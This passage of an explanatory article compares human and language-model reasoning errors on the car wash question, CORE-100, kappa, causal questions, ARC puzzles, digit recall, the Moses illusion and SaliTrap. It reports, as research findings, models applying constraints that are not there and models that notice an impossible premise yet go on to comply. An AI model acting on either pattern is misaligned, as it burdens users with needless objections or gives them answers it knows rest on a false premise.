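| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
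| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. For three of them (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), the difference could be due to chance, because their 95 percent confidence intervals include the raters' figure of 0.867.

The human selectivity of 0.867 is also too high, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep. A scenario was kept only if at least four of the five raters agreed, so the raters' pA had to be at least 0.8 and their pR at most 0.2. Their selectivity therefore couldn't fall below 0.6, however they did on the discarded scenarios. No such minimum applied to GPT-5.4, which scored 0.610. A new group of raters would give a fairer comparison and would probably score somewhat below 0.867.

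The selection may have affected the car wash question. The number of HOB's car wash and gift card scenario, A1-001, is on the list of 15 scenarios that failed the raters' checks even after a rewrite. The list doesn't give the exact reason, but the failure somewhat supports those who found the question unclear.

On CORE-100, all ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one, so their mistakes were mostly the opposite of the viral one. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the constrained option in both versions of 19 scenarios, and it didn't usually miss the constraint in any scenario. Applying a needless constraint is like advising someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card. The advice wastes a little fuel but gets the job done, so it is unlikely to go viral.

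Presence scenarios were again the exception, with a pA of 0.73 over all ten models, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 on the other types. One scenario asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on your car, and on average the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 got the presence questions right in 47 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always got them right.

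Changing the prompt can fix the mistake on the original question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0 to between 85 and 100 percent this way. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy could drop to 30 percent or less when a prompt that worked was placed inside a longer one. On CORE-100, only one of twelve planned comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of harder traps. The models did worse on these, and the best avoided 54.8 percent, though the researchers deliberately kept questions that had made a model fail.

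### Later runs of the original question

Later runs show that the mistake is still easy to reproduce with the original question, although some experts expected it to disappear soon. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says in the company's article that people can no longer reproduce it because the question is on Reddit and models have learned it. Li and colleagues likewise warn that training on the viral question may have raised their Active scores.

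In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) collected 51 runs from ordinary chat apps on 3 May 2026, asking about a car wash 100 feet away. Under the rules in *The Carwash Test*, which describes his method, only the first reply in a new chat counts. The apps were right in 30 runs and wrong in 21.

Letting models reason before they answer made a large difference in ChatGPT. Every OpenAI model Horrocks tried there failed with this setting off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. This fits the view of Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, that the failures come mostly from small models and models with "thinking" switched off. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed even with thinking on, and a smaller Qwen model passed either way. Most of these results come from a single run each, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

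Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll, includes newer models. It asked 50 models the question once each, and 36 answered walk and 13 answered drive. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pro answered drive because the car has to be there, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 answered walk. Three of the 13 models that answered drive gave bad reasons. GPT-5.4 pro, for example, wrote that walking 50 metres would be time-consuming and physically demanding. The other 10, about 20 percent of the 49, gave the right answer for the right reason.

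The poll also shows that a single result is weak evidence about a model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right at least 96 percent of the time on the presence questions in CORE-100, yet all four chose to walk. Opus 4.6 had also been right ten times out of ten in Opper's February test. In a smaller poll by Opper, it again chose to drive, as did GPT-5.2, which had been wrong all ten times in February. So at least one of the 33 models could give the correct answer.

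Chance explains part of this, but a failure after ten correct answers out of ten suggests that the conditions also differed. Opper's poll offers the options "You should walk" and "You should drive", whereas its February test used single words. The software may also have let the models reason more in one test than in the other.

### The gap that remains

On CORE-100, the raters got 6.7 percent of the questions wrong, counting both versions equally. The ten models got 14 percent wrong on average. The best model did slightly better than the raters, and GPT-5.4 got nearly 20 percent wrong. Since the selection of scenarios favoured the raters, the real difference is probably somewhat smaller.

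The gap is much wider on the original question. Roughly 70 percent of casually surveyed people got it right, compared with about 20 percent of runs in Opper's large test and 27 percent of the models in its later poll. The models' averages depend heavily on which models Opper included, and many were small or old. These averages still matter to users, because companies offer small models and chat apps don't always let a model reason before answering.

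Even Llama 4 Scout, the least selective model in CORE-100, scored 0.41, whereas a model that ignored the constraints completely would score about 0. The models do take the constraint into account, but a tempting detail can outweigh it, especially when the constraint is that someone has to bring an object along. They seem to give the right fact too little weight, which doesn't support the idea that they have no grasp of errands.

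It's less clear whether people have the same weakness. Many of Rapidata's respondents also chose to walk, but Li and colleagues don't break down the raters' mistakes by type of constraint, and nobody has given a large group of ordinary people both halves of the pairs. The comparison also lacks the newest models. CORE-100 left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and neither it nor Opper's polls include the flagship models released in late summer 2026.

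## Whether models and people make the same mistakes

On CORE-100, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same as the human raters, but it may have missed quite different questions. The more its mistakes overlap with people's, the better users can use their experience with people to predict where it fails.

### Counting shared mistakes

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed *error consistency* as a measure of how much two solvers' mistakes overlap. You give both solvers the same questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two good solvers will agree most of the time because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

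If the accuracies are p1 and p2, and the mistakes have nothing to do with each other, then

expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Error consistency, written as the Greek letter kappa, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the solvers fail exactly the same questions. A negative kappa means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

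Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person gets 71 percent of 200 questions right, a model gets 87 percent right, and they are both right or both wrong on 75 percent. The agreement expected by chance is 0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13, or about 0.655, which gives a kappa of about 0.27. The model missed 26 questions, and the person also missed 17 of them, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance.

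Kappa can't reach 1 in this example because the person made 58 mistakes and the model made only 26. Even if the person had also missed all 26 of the questions the model missed, kappa would be only about 0.54. So when a model becomes much more accurate than people, its kappa can fall even if people also make all of its remaining mistakes.

Geirhos and his co-authors developed the measure for image recognition. They had people and neural networks name objects in altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' mistakes overlapped with each other's even more than people's did. Kappa between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks were much older than today's chatbots and were trained only to label pictures, so the result doesn't carry over to language models.

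A high kappa also doesn't prove that two solvers work the same way, since two sorting programs can use different methods and produce the same list. Kappa ignores which wrong answer each solver gave. This makes no difference when a question has only two options, but it matters a lot when the question is open-ended.

### Soup and compass directions

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) has the most direct comparison on everyday questions. They wrote 433 short questions about cause and effect, each with two possible answers, and tested 142 people and 46 language models on them. Each person answered 55 questions. On average, people got 71 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

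In one question, soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. People and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, the intended answer is "colder", but people and models both often choose "warmer". People do much better when they are told that the soup got colder and have to say where it was.

Other questions are about compass directions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People got 64 percent of questions like this right when they involved a distant place and 58 percent when they involved something nearby, such as a painting. The models also did better with distant places, although the distance doesn't change the answer.

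Google's Gemma-4-12B matched people best. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 11 categories and asked each kind about either the cause or the outcome. Across these 22 groups, the correlation between the model's scores and people's accuracy was 0.89. The match was weaker for individual questions. On a further set of scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant object, the correlation was 0.40.

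Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group to check whether participants made mistakes because they weren't paying attention. The group had 70 people according to the results section and 49 according to the methods section. The researchers later repeated questions that a participant had got wrong. By their estimate, a wrong answer the first time made a wrong answer the second time 3.84 times as likely, a pattern that random tapping wouldn't produce. Participants also wrote short defences of their wrong answers.

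So far the evidence supports people who say that critics forget to ask how humans would do, but the strongest models answered less like people. GPT-5.2 was right 87 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 90 percent, both well above the human average. Gemma-4-12B was right only 61 percent of the time, yet Studdiford and Lupyan found that its answers resembled people's more than those of the two stronger models did. The stronger models avoided many mistakes that people often make.

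Some of that lower resemblance comes from the same arithmetic that limits kappa, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to share with people. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on questions that more people got wrong, so the questions that people find hard may take it more work too, even when it gets them right.

### Switching off parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. They studied *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

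They first wrote six variants of each question. Three changed an object that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain, and three changed a fact that reverses the answer, for example by replacing north with south. They then ran the original question through the model, replaced a single head's output with its output from one of the variants, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. They called the head content-sensitive if changing the object had the larger effect, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the crucial fact did.

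Finally, they switched off heads by setting the heads' output to zero. Gemma-4-12B quickly became less like people when they switched off its most content-sensitive heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads affected the resemblance less than switching off the same number of heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way. They conclude that the models give human-like answers because the models match patterns in the particular objects and words of a question, and that people probably do much the same.

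Switching off content-sensitive heads also lowered the model's accuracy more than switching off random ones. These heads tend to be in the model's earlier layers, where damage may affect everything computed afterwards. The model may therefore have resembled people less partly because it worked worse overall. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about people or GPT-5.2. The conclusion about people rests on the similarity between their answers and the model's, and outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.2's internal components.

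### Mistakes that may not be mistakes

Asked what happens to coffee on a table after Ali turns on the stove, 79 percent of people gave the intended answer, that it gets colder. Fewer than 1 percent gave that answer when the coffee was replaced with stew.

If more than 99 percent of people give the "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. A reader may assume that a story mentions the stove for a reason, and that Ali is about to heat the stew. CORE-100 kept a scenario only if its raters mostly agreed on the answers, so it couldn't have included the stew question with "colder" as the right answer. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions have some ambiguity, which is why they ask for the more likely of two options. The retest doesn't rule out ambiguity as the cause, because someone who reads a question in an unintended way will probably read it that way again.

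In the compass questions, though, "south" is a real mistake, because turning around doesn't change where Chicago is. People can recognise the mistake when they stop to think.

The measured human accuracy of 71 percent is therefore probably a bit too low. People and weaker models may also give similar answers partly because they read stories in a similar way, which isn't really a defect. A strong model that answers "colder" may be reasoning better than people, or it may just be reading more literally.

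Grid puzzles have a similar problem, since several rules can fit the same examples. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built 200 puzzles around familiar things, such as melting ice and candles on a cake, and found that models did worse than undergraduates. When more than one rule fitted the examples, they counted the one most natural to humans as correct. That is sensible for a test of everyday analogies, but it means a model can find a rule that fits every example and still fail.

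### Wrong rules for grid puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models and people make the same mistakes on the original ARC puzzles. Solvers fill in the answer grid cell by cell, so a wrong answer contains far more information than a wrong choice between two options. The human answers came from a dataset of more than 1,700 people.

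For each puzzle, the researchers had a short computer program that produces the right answer. They gave one of Google's Gemini models this program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that wrong answer. They did this 15 times for each distinct wrong answer. Then they ran every changed program and kept those whose output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. Each program they kept is a guess at the rule the solver followed.

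After likely misclicks and answers that merely copied a grid were removed, the method reproduced 49.1 percent of the remaining wrong answers from people. It reproduced between 51.5 and 62.8 percent of the wrong answers from the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a rule that turns the rightmost shape red, which works on the first two examples but fails on the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error among both people and models.

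Both people and models also tended to oversimplify. On the puzzles with handwritten programs, the programs for people's wrong answers were 19.1 percent shorter than the correct programs. The method itself tends to shorten programs, but when the researchers applied it to correct answers, the programs were only 5.2 percent shorter. Models oversimplified most when they reasoned least. At high reasoning effort, the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers were 18.6 percent shorter than those for correct answers, compared with 29.3 percent shorter at low effort.

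Few of the mistakes could be defended as following a rule that worked on every example. Such a rule fit only 1.7 percent of the human errors that the method reproduced, and 6.7 percent of those made by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study.

LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using counts of the operations in each program. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, a classifier would correctly tell which was which 65 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For Qwen3.5-27B and for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, both of which solved more puzzles than people, the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and the difference could be due to chance. Errors from the less accurate settings were easier to tell from human errors.

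This seems to contradict Studdiford and Lupyan, who found that stronger models were less like people. LeGris and colleagues found that the models' success rates on individual puzzles correlated only weakly with people's (0.30 to 0.34), but more strongly with each other's (0.49 to 0.82). The two results are compatible because a strong model tends to fail on different puzzles from people, but when both fail on the same one, they often seem to have picked similar wrong rules.

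However, the classifiers received only the errors that a few changed lines could reproduce. This left out about half the errors, and the strangest may well be among them. The comparison also covers just 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made at least one mistake. It shows that many model errors look human, but it can't rule out that a large group of them don't.

### Forgotten digits

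People and models differ more clearly on memory tests. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people and nine models to repeat lists of digits. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average. The models repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, so they made no errors to compare with people's.

To get the models to make mistakes, the researchers told them to imitate a person with limited memory. Of the models' wrong answers, 87 percent still had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. A typical wrong answer from a model changed only one or two digits in the middle of the list. People were more likely to make several errors in a row. After one wrong digit, they got the next one wrong 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for the models.

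The models behind these figures were asked to make mistakes, so the figures measure how well a model can imitate human forgetting. They are poor evidence about the mistakes a model makes without being asked to.

A second method actually limited the models' memory, in a way based on human psychology. The model could save only four short notes about the list and had to answer from those. Its mistakes still weren't like people's. It often left off the end of the list, and after one wrong digit it got the next one wrong 94.1 percent of the time.

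### Which questions are hard

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that were easy for people were also easier for models, but that people could not count on the models to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty, however low. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar examples, which they describe as anecdotal, from newer models including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

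A more recent paper, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), also finds a weak link between the mistakes of people and models. It uses the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters and must include one particular letter in every word. The paper compares the results of 10,000 players on each of 58 puzzles with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and several Qwen3 models. The correlation between how often people missed a word and how often models did was between 0.28 and 0.42.

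The exceptions included "data", "loll" and "acai", which between 83 and 91 percent of players found but the models missed in 94 to 98 percent of runs. Tuck and Verma think that models favour words with likely-looking spellings and so miss unusual ones. None of the models listed a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer, so they weren't ignoring the rules. However, the players had some help from the game's optional hints, and the study didn't include the largest models.

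Exams allow a comparison with stronger models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models, including GPT-5, questions from medical, English and college admission exams whose difficulty for real students was known. They treated the models as if they were a class of students and estimated the difficulty of each question from which models got it right, using a standard formula:

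probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each model also rated how hard the questions would be for students. These ratings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty, and the difficulty estimated from the models' own mistakes matched it even less well. That weaker match is less surprising given that many questions students found hard were trivial for the models. When nearly every model gets a question right, there are few mistakes from which to estimate its difficulty.

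*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies in which models marked short school answers, found a similar mismatch. Models did not reliably do worse on the questions that human markers disagreed about.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* suggests that human markers disagree when the marking rules are vague, while models often make mistakes on things like children's spelling.

Models resemble each other more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two solvers who picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same tendency on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 14 of the same questions and chose the same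 wrong option on ten of them. With Claude Opus 4.7 the match was six out of 12, which could be due to chance. Some shared answers may also point to a faulty answer key, as with the stew. But if the answers really are wrong, asking a second model to check the first will catch fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were unrelated.

Schneier and Sanders's claim that model errors turn up almost anywhere is too strong, since correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with human difficulty are well above zero. But they are right about the practical problem. With a correlation that weak, a model still gets many questions wrong that most people find easy, so a user who checks only the parts that look hard will miss some of its mistakes. The wrong answers often resemble people's. Weaker models are misled by many of the same everyday questions as people, and on grid puzzles even fairly strong models use rules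 that are too simple, much as people do.

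## Missing knowledge or knowledge not used

Someone who tells you to walk to the car wash almost certainly knows that a car has to be there to be washed, and just didn't think of it. A model that gives the same advice might lack this fact or might have it and fail to use it, and we can't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's *competence*, what it is able to do, from its *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with AI have neglected this distinction. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim" and has only made a performance error, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the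 language lacks the competence.

Psychologists often face this problem with babies. Babies who drop their favourite toys may not know that objects fall, or they may simply have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows, which they only had to watch. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, apparently because they expected the objects to fall.

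A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

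Firestone recommends similar adjustments for machines, mostly with examples from image recognition. One network labeled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle with high confidence, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to choose from such labels agreed with networks more often than chance would predict. These adjustments don't explain every difference. Nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and neither the answer options nor the sharpness of human eyesight could explain this.

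Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They think researchers readily suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, but rarely consider that a model might have failed despite having it.

One example concerns sentences with nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. An early comparison found that people did better than models. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

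Another example involves an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. Its stored knowledge stayed the same throughout, but it favoured "jars" after a few rounds of calculation and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

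### The Moses illusion

People also fail to use what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, even though they know the story is about Noah. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson reported this *Moses illusion* in 1981. In their first experiment, people saw sentences on a computer for five seconds each, including four questions that contained a wrong term. The researchers also checked whether people knew the correct facts. On average, people answered these four questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3 percent of the time.

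The time limit may have contributed, but it wasn't the whole cause. In later experiments, people worked through a booklet with one sentence per page. They overlooked the wrong term 35.8 percent of the time in questions and 26.5 percent of the time in statements they had to judge true or false. These averages depend heavily on the choice of questions. When the experimenters used four replacements that only sounded like the right word, people overlooked one of them 53 percent of the time and the other three almost never.

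The best-supported explanation, described in *The Moses illusion*, is that people first check roughly whether a question fits what they know, and inspect it carefully only if something seems off. Moses passes the rough check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God gave commands involving water. The illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead of Moses. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accepted a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, even though they knew he was a jazz musician.

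Nobody concludes from this that people don't know who Noah was, so a silly answer from a model doesn't by itself show that it lacks the relevant fact. But the comparison with the car wash is imperfect, because someone who answers "two" has overlooked the questioner's slip and still given an answer that is true of the Ark, while someone who walks to the car wash doesn't get the car cleaned.

A hard-to-read font can reduce the illusion. In two experiments reported in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, people who read the questions in such a font noticed the wrong name more often, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a question with nothing wrong in it. The font seems to have made people less willing to trust their first thought, whether it was right or wrong.

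### Requests with an impossible premise

SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' set of harder traps, tests something similar in models. Each of its 1,145 requests depends on something impossible but includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a user wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks about the change. A good answer points out the problem instead of calculating.

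Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8 percent of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5 percent, eight models avoided fewer than 30 percent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 percent.

These scores don't measure everyday error rates, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested candidate requests on four strong models, disguised the trap better if a model avoided it, and kept requests that a model failed. All four, including Claude Opus 4.7, were also among the 12 models in the final test. The researchers didn't test any people, so we don't know how many would start working out the trips with the funnel.

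In many of the failures, the model mentioned the problem. GLM-5.1, for example, recognised the trap early but complied anyway in 44 percent of its answers. Wu and colleagues write that GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 comply more than 80 percent of the time when they notice something wrong, but this leaves out the cases where the model noticed the problem and properly refused. With those included, the figure is about 56 percent for both.

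For four of the models, the researchers then repeated the questions where the model had noticed the trap but complied, in three different ways. They added a hint that the premise might be impossible, told the model that it was, or dropped the request and asked only whether the thing was feasible. The table shows how often the new answer was right.

| Way of asking again | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
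| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Told outright | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Asked about the fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence", meaning that the models have the knowledge but the request doesn't bring it out. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it covers only answers in which the models had already shown the knowledge by noticing the trap. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the trap but still complied with the request in only 13.2 percent of its original answers. The researchers classed another 41.1 percent as outright failures and didn't ask about those again.

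Another of their experiments gives better evidence, because it covers all 1,145 requests. They told two models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions would allow the task. GLM-5.1 then avoided 57.4 percent of the traps, up from 25.9 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5 percent, up from 13.4 percent. Outright failures fell from 27.1 to 0.4 percent for GLM-5.1 and from 43 to 5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. So the models probably had the relevant knowledge in most cases where they originally failed to mention it.

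GLM-5.1 almost never missed the problem completely, but it mishandled about 42 percent of the requests. It seems to have trouble acting on an objection as well as thinking of one. This could come partly from training that rewards a model for doing what users ask.

But every request in SaliTrap has an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, as long as it could find the right objection. SaliTrap would also need ordinary requests, such as moving the sand in a bucket, to show whether the instruction improves judgment or just makes models more suspicious.

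### Instructions that fix the car wash answer

After an interview-coaching program answered the car wash question correctly, Jo, an independent researcher, wanted to know which part of the program's instructions to the model was responsible. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Right first answers out of 20 |
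| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a method for answering interview questions. It makes the model write down what it needs to accomplish before it recommends anything. In all 17 right answers with STAR alone, the model described the task mainly in terms of the car, for example as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described the task in terms of the person.

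The facts about the user included that she was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, but stating this fixed only 6 of 20 answers. If the main problem were that the original question is unclear about where the car is, as critics complain, stating the location should have fixed nearly all of them.

When Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. Without other instructions, the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The question is leading, as Jo admits, but it doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model must have got that from somewhere else.

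The difference between 0 and 17 right answers is far too large to be chance. But the differences between 17, 19 and 20 could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that facts about the user or further background add anything once the model uses STAR. The study also covers only one question and one model.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the STAR method inside the coaching program's current instructions, which were more than 60 lines long. With the short instructions from the first study, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right all 100 times. With the long instructions, it was right 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 out of 20 for another. These runs didn't use the model's separate reasoning mode.

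Jo thinks the long instructions did harm because they included "lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give a conclusion before working through the steps. An early conclusion can influence everything the model writes after it. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model began with "Walk", but then wrote out the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

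This probably isn't the full explanation. If the model usually committed to an answer before finding the problem, its longer answers should have mentioned it. But in the main experiment, they never mentioned it for one profile and mentioned it in only 7 of 20 runs for the other. The long instructions also told the model to play a job candidate answering an interviewer, so they changed more than the amount of text. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we can't tell how much the short instructions contributed to its perfect score.

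### Do the fixes improve judgment?

Jo's studies share SaliTrap's weakness because driving was always the right answer. Li and colleagues could avoid this problem with CORE-100 because half of its questions have no constraint that applies.

They tested three instructions on each of four models, for 12 comparisons planned in advance. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. Only telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal reliably raised selectivity, and by just 0.041. Six of the 12 estimates were slightly negative.

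When GPT-5.4 was told to list conditions, it identified real constraints about as well as before but applied unnecessary ones 4.9 percentage points more often. Another instruction, which the researchers excluded from their main analysis, told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because R1 started identifying constraints that didn't exist. Hard-to-read fonts similarly made people worse at questions with nothing wrong in them.

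Combined scores can also hide what an instruction does. In the researchers' broader benchmark, HOB, an instruction to list conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten runs from 51.2 to 57.8 percent. The gain came from questions where the constraint had been removed. On questions where a constraint applied, the model's score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent, so the higher combined score doesn't show that it got better at noticing constraints.

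These results contradict Jo's less than they might seem to. Sonnet 4.5 always failed Jo's question without instructions, so an instruction had plenty of room to help. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 already got every question with a real constraint right, so an instruction could only help by making it stop applying unnecessary constraints, and a reminder to think about what the goal requires isn't well suited to that. An average over 100 scenarios could also hide a gain on the few that resemble the car wash. Jo could settle part of this by asking Sonnet 4.5 about buying a gift card, with the STAR method included.

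Li and colleagues also tried stating the missing fact, for example that a couch is far too heavy to carry. Models that often missed constraints did better with this fact than with an irrelevant remark about the couch's fabric. The gain was 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout and at most 0.07 for the stronger models. But stating the fact would help both a model that had never learned it and one that had overlooked it, so we can't tell from this result which happened.

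### Which ability is missing?

There is fairly strong evidence that the models know the facts behind the best-known mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself 19 times out of 20 after one question that didn't contain the answer, which is unlikely to be luck. Similarly, Claude named a suitable algorithm for Sotala's puzzle once he asked about the general method. So these models probably know what happens at a car wash, at least the ones that researchers have asked.

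But knowing a fact and thinking of it at the right moment are different abilities, and everyday planning requires both. Millière and Rathkopf would excuse a failure only if its cause has nothing to do with the ability in question. Their clearest case is a model that assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences but does worse when asked which of two sentences is better English. Talking about grammar is a separate skill from using it, so this failure doesn't count against the model's ability to use grammar. But noticing that the car has to come along is part of planning a trip to the car wash, and it is the only hard part of the question.

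A person who falls for the Moses illusion also lacks a reliable habit of checking questions against what he knows. We don't usually call this a missing ability because everyone has the same weakness and it rarely causes trouble. So the illusion doesn't show that models are as good as people at thinking of relevant facts. To show that, we would have to compare models and people on the same practical questions. On CORE-100, most models were less selective than the raters.

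A hidden ability also doesn't help users who don't know how to bring it out. Users who can ask the right follow-up question about the car wash have already noticed the problem, so they don't need the advice. A general instruction such as "check whether this is possible" doesn't require them to know the answer, but they would have to add it to every request and put up with some unnecessary objections.

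The distinction matters more to developers. If a model lacked the facts, developers would have to teach it a huge number of them. If the model has the facts but doesn't use them, developers can give it time to write out the goal before it answers, or train it on pairs of requests where the same objection is right in one and wrong in the other. Horrocks's ChatGPT runs suggest that extra time already fixes a lot of these mistakes.

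## Tasks that combine text, images and action

Extra time to reason helps a model only if it is working on the right problem. When part of the problem is in a picture, the model first has to extract that information, and some defenders of language models blame this step for many obvious mistakes. Researchers have tested this explanation by giving models the same problem in words and in pictures.

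### How a picture gets into a language model

A language model works on *vectors*, which are lists of numbers. For text, it looks up a stored vector for each word-sized chunk. It can't look up a picture this way, so most chatbots that accept images use a second network called a *vision encoder*. The process usually goes like this:

1. The software resizes the picture to fit a size limit and cuts it into small square patches, for example 16 pixels wide.
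2. It lists the colour values in each patch. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives 768 numbers.
3. The encoder turns each list into a vector, adds information about where the patch was, and repeatedly updates each vector using the others. A patch that contains a bit of black line can then come to represent part of a clock hand.
4. A smaller component, the *projection module*, converts the results into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. Many systems also merge neighbouring patches to save computation.
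5. The language model receives these vectors together with the ones for the text, and writes its answer.

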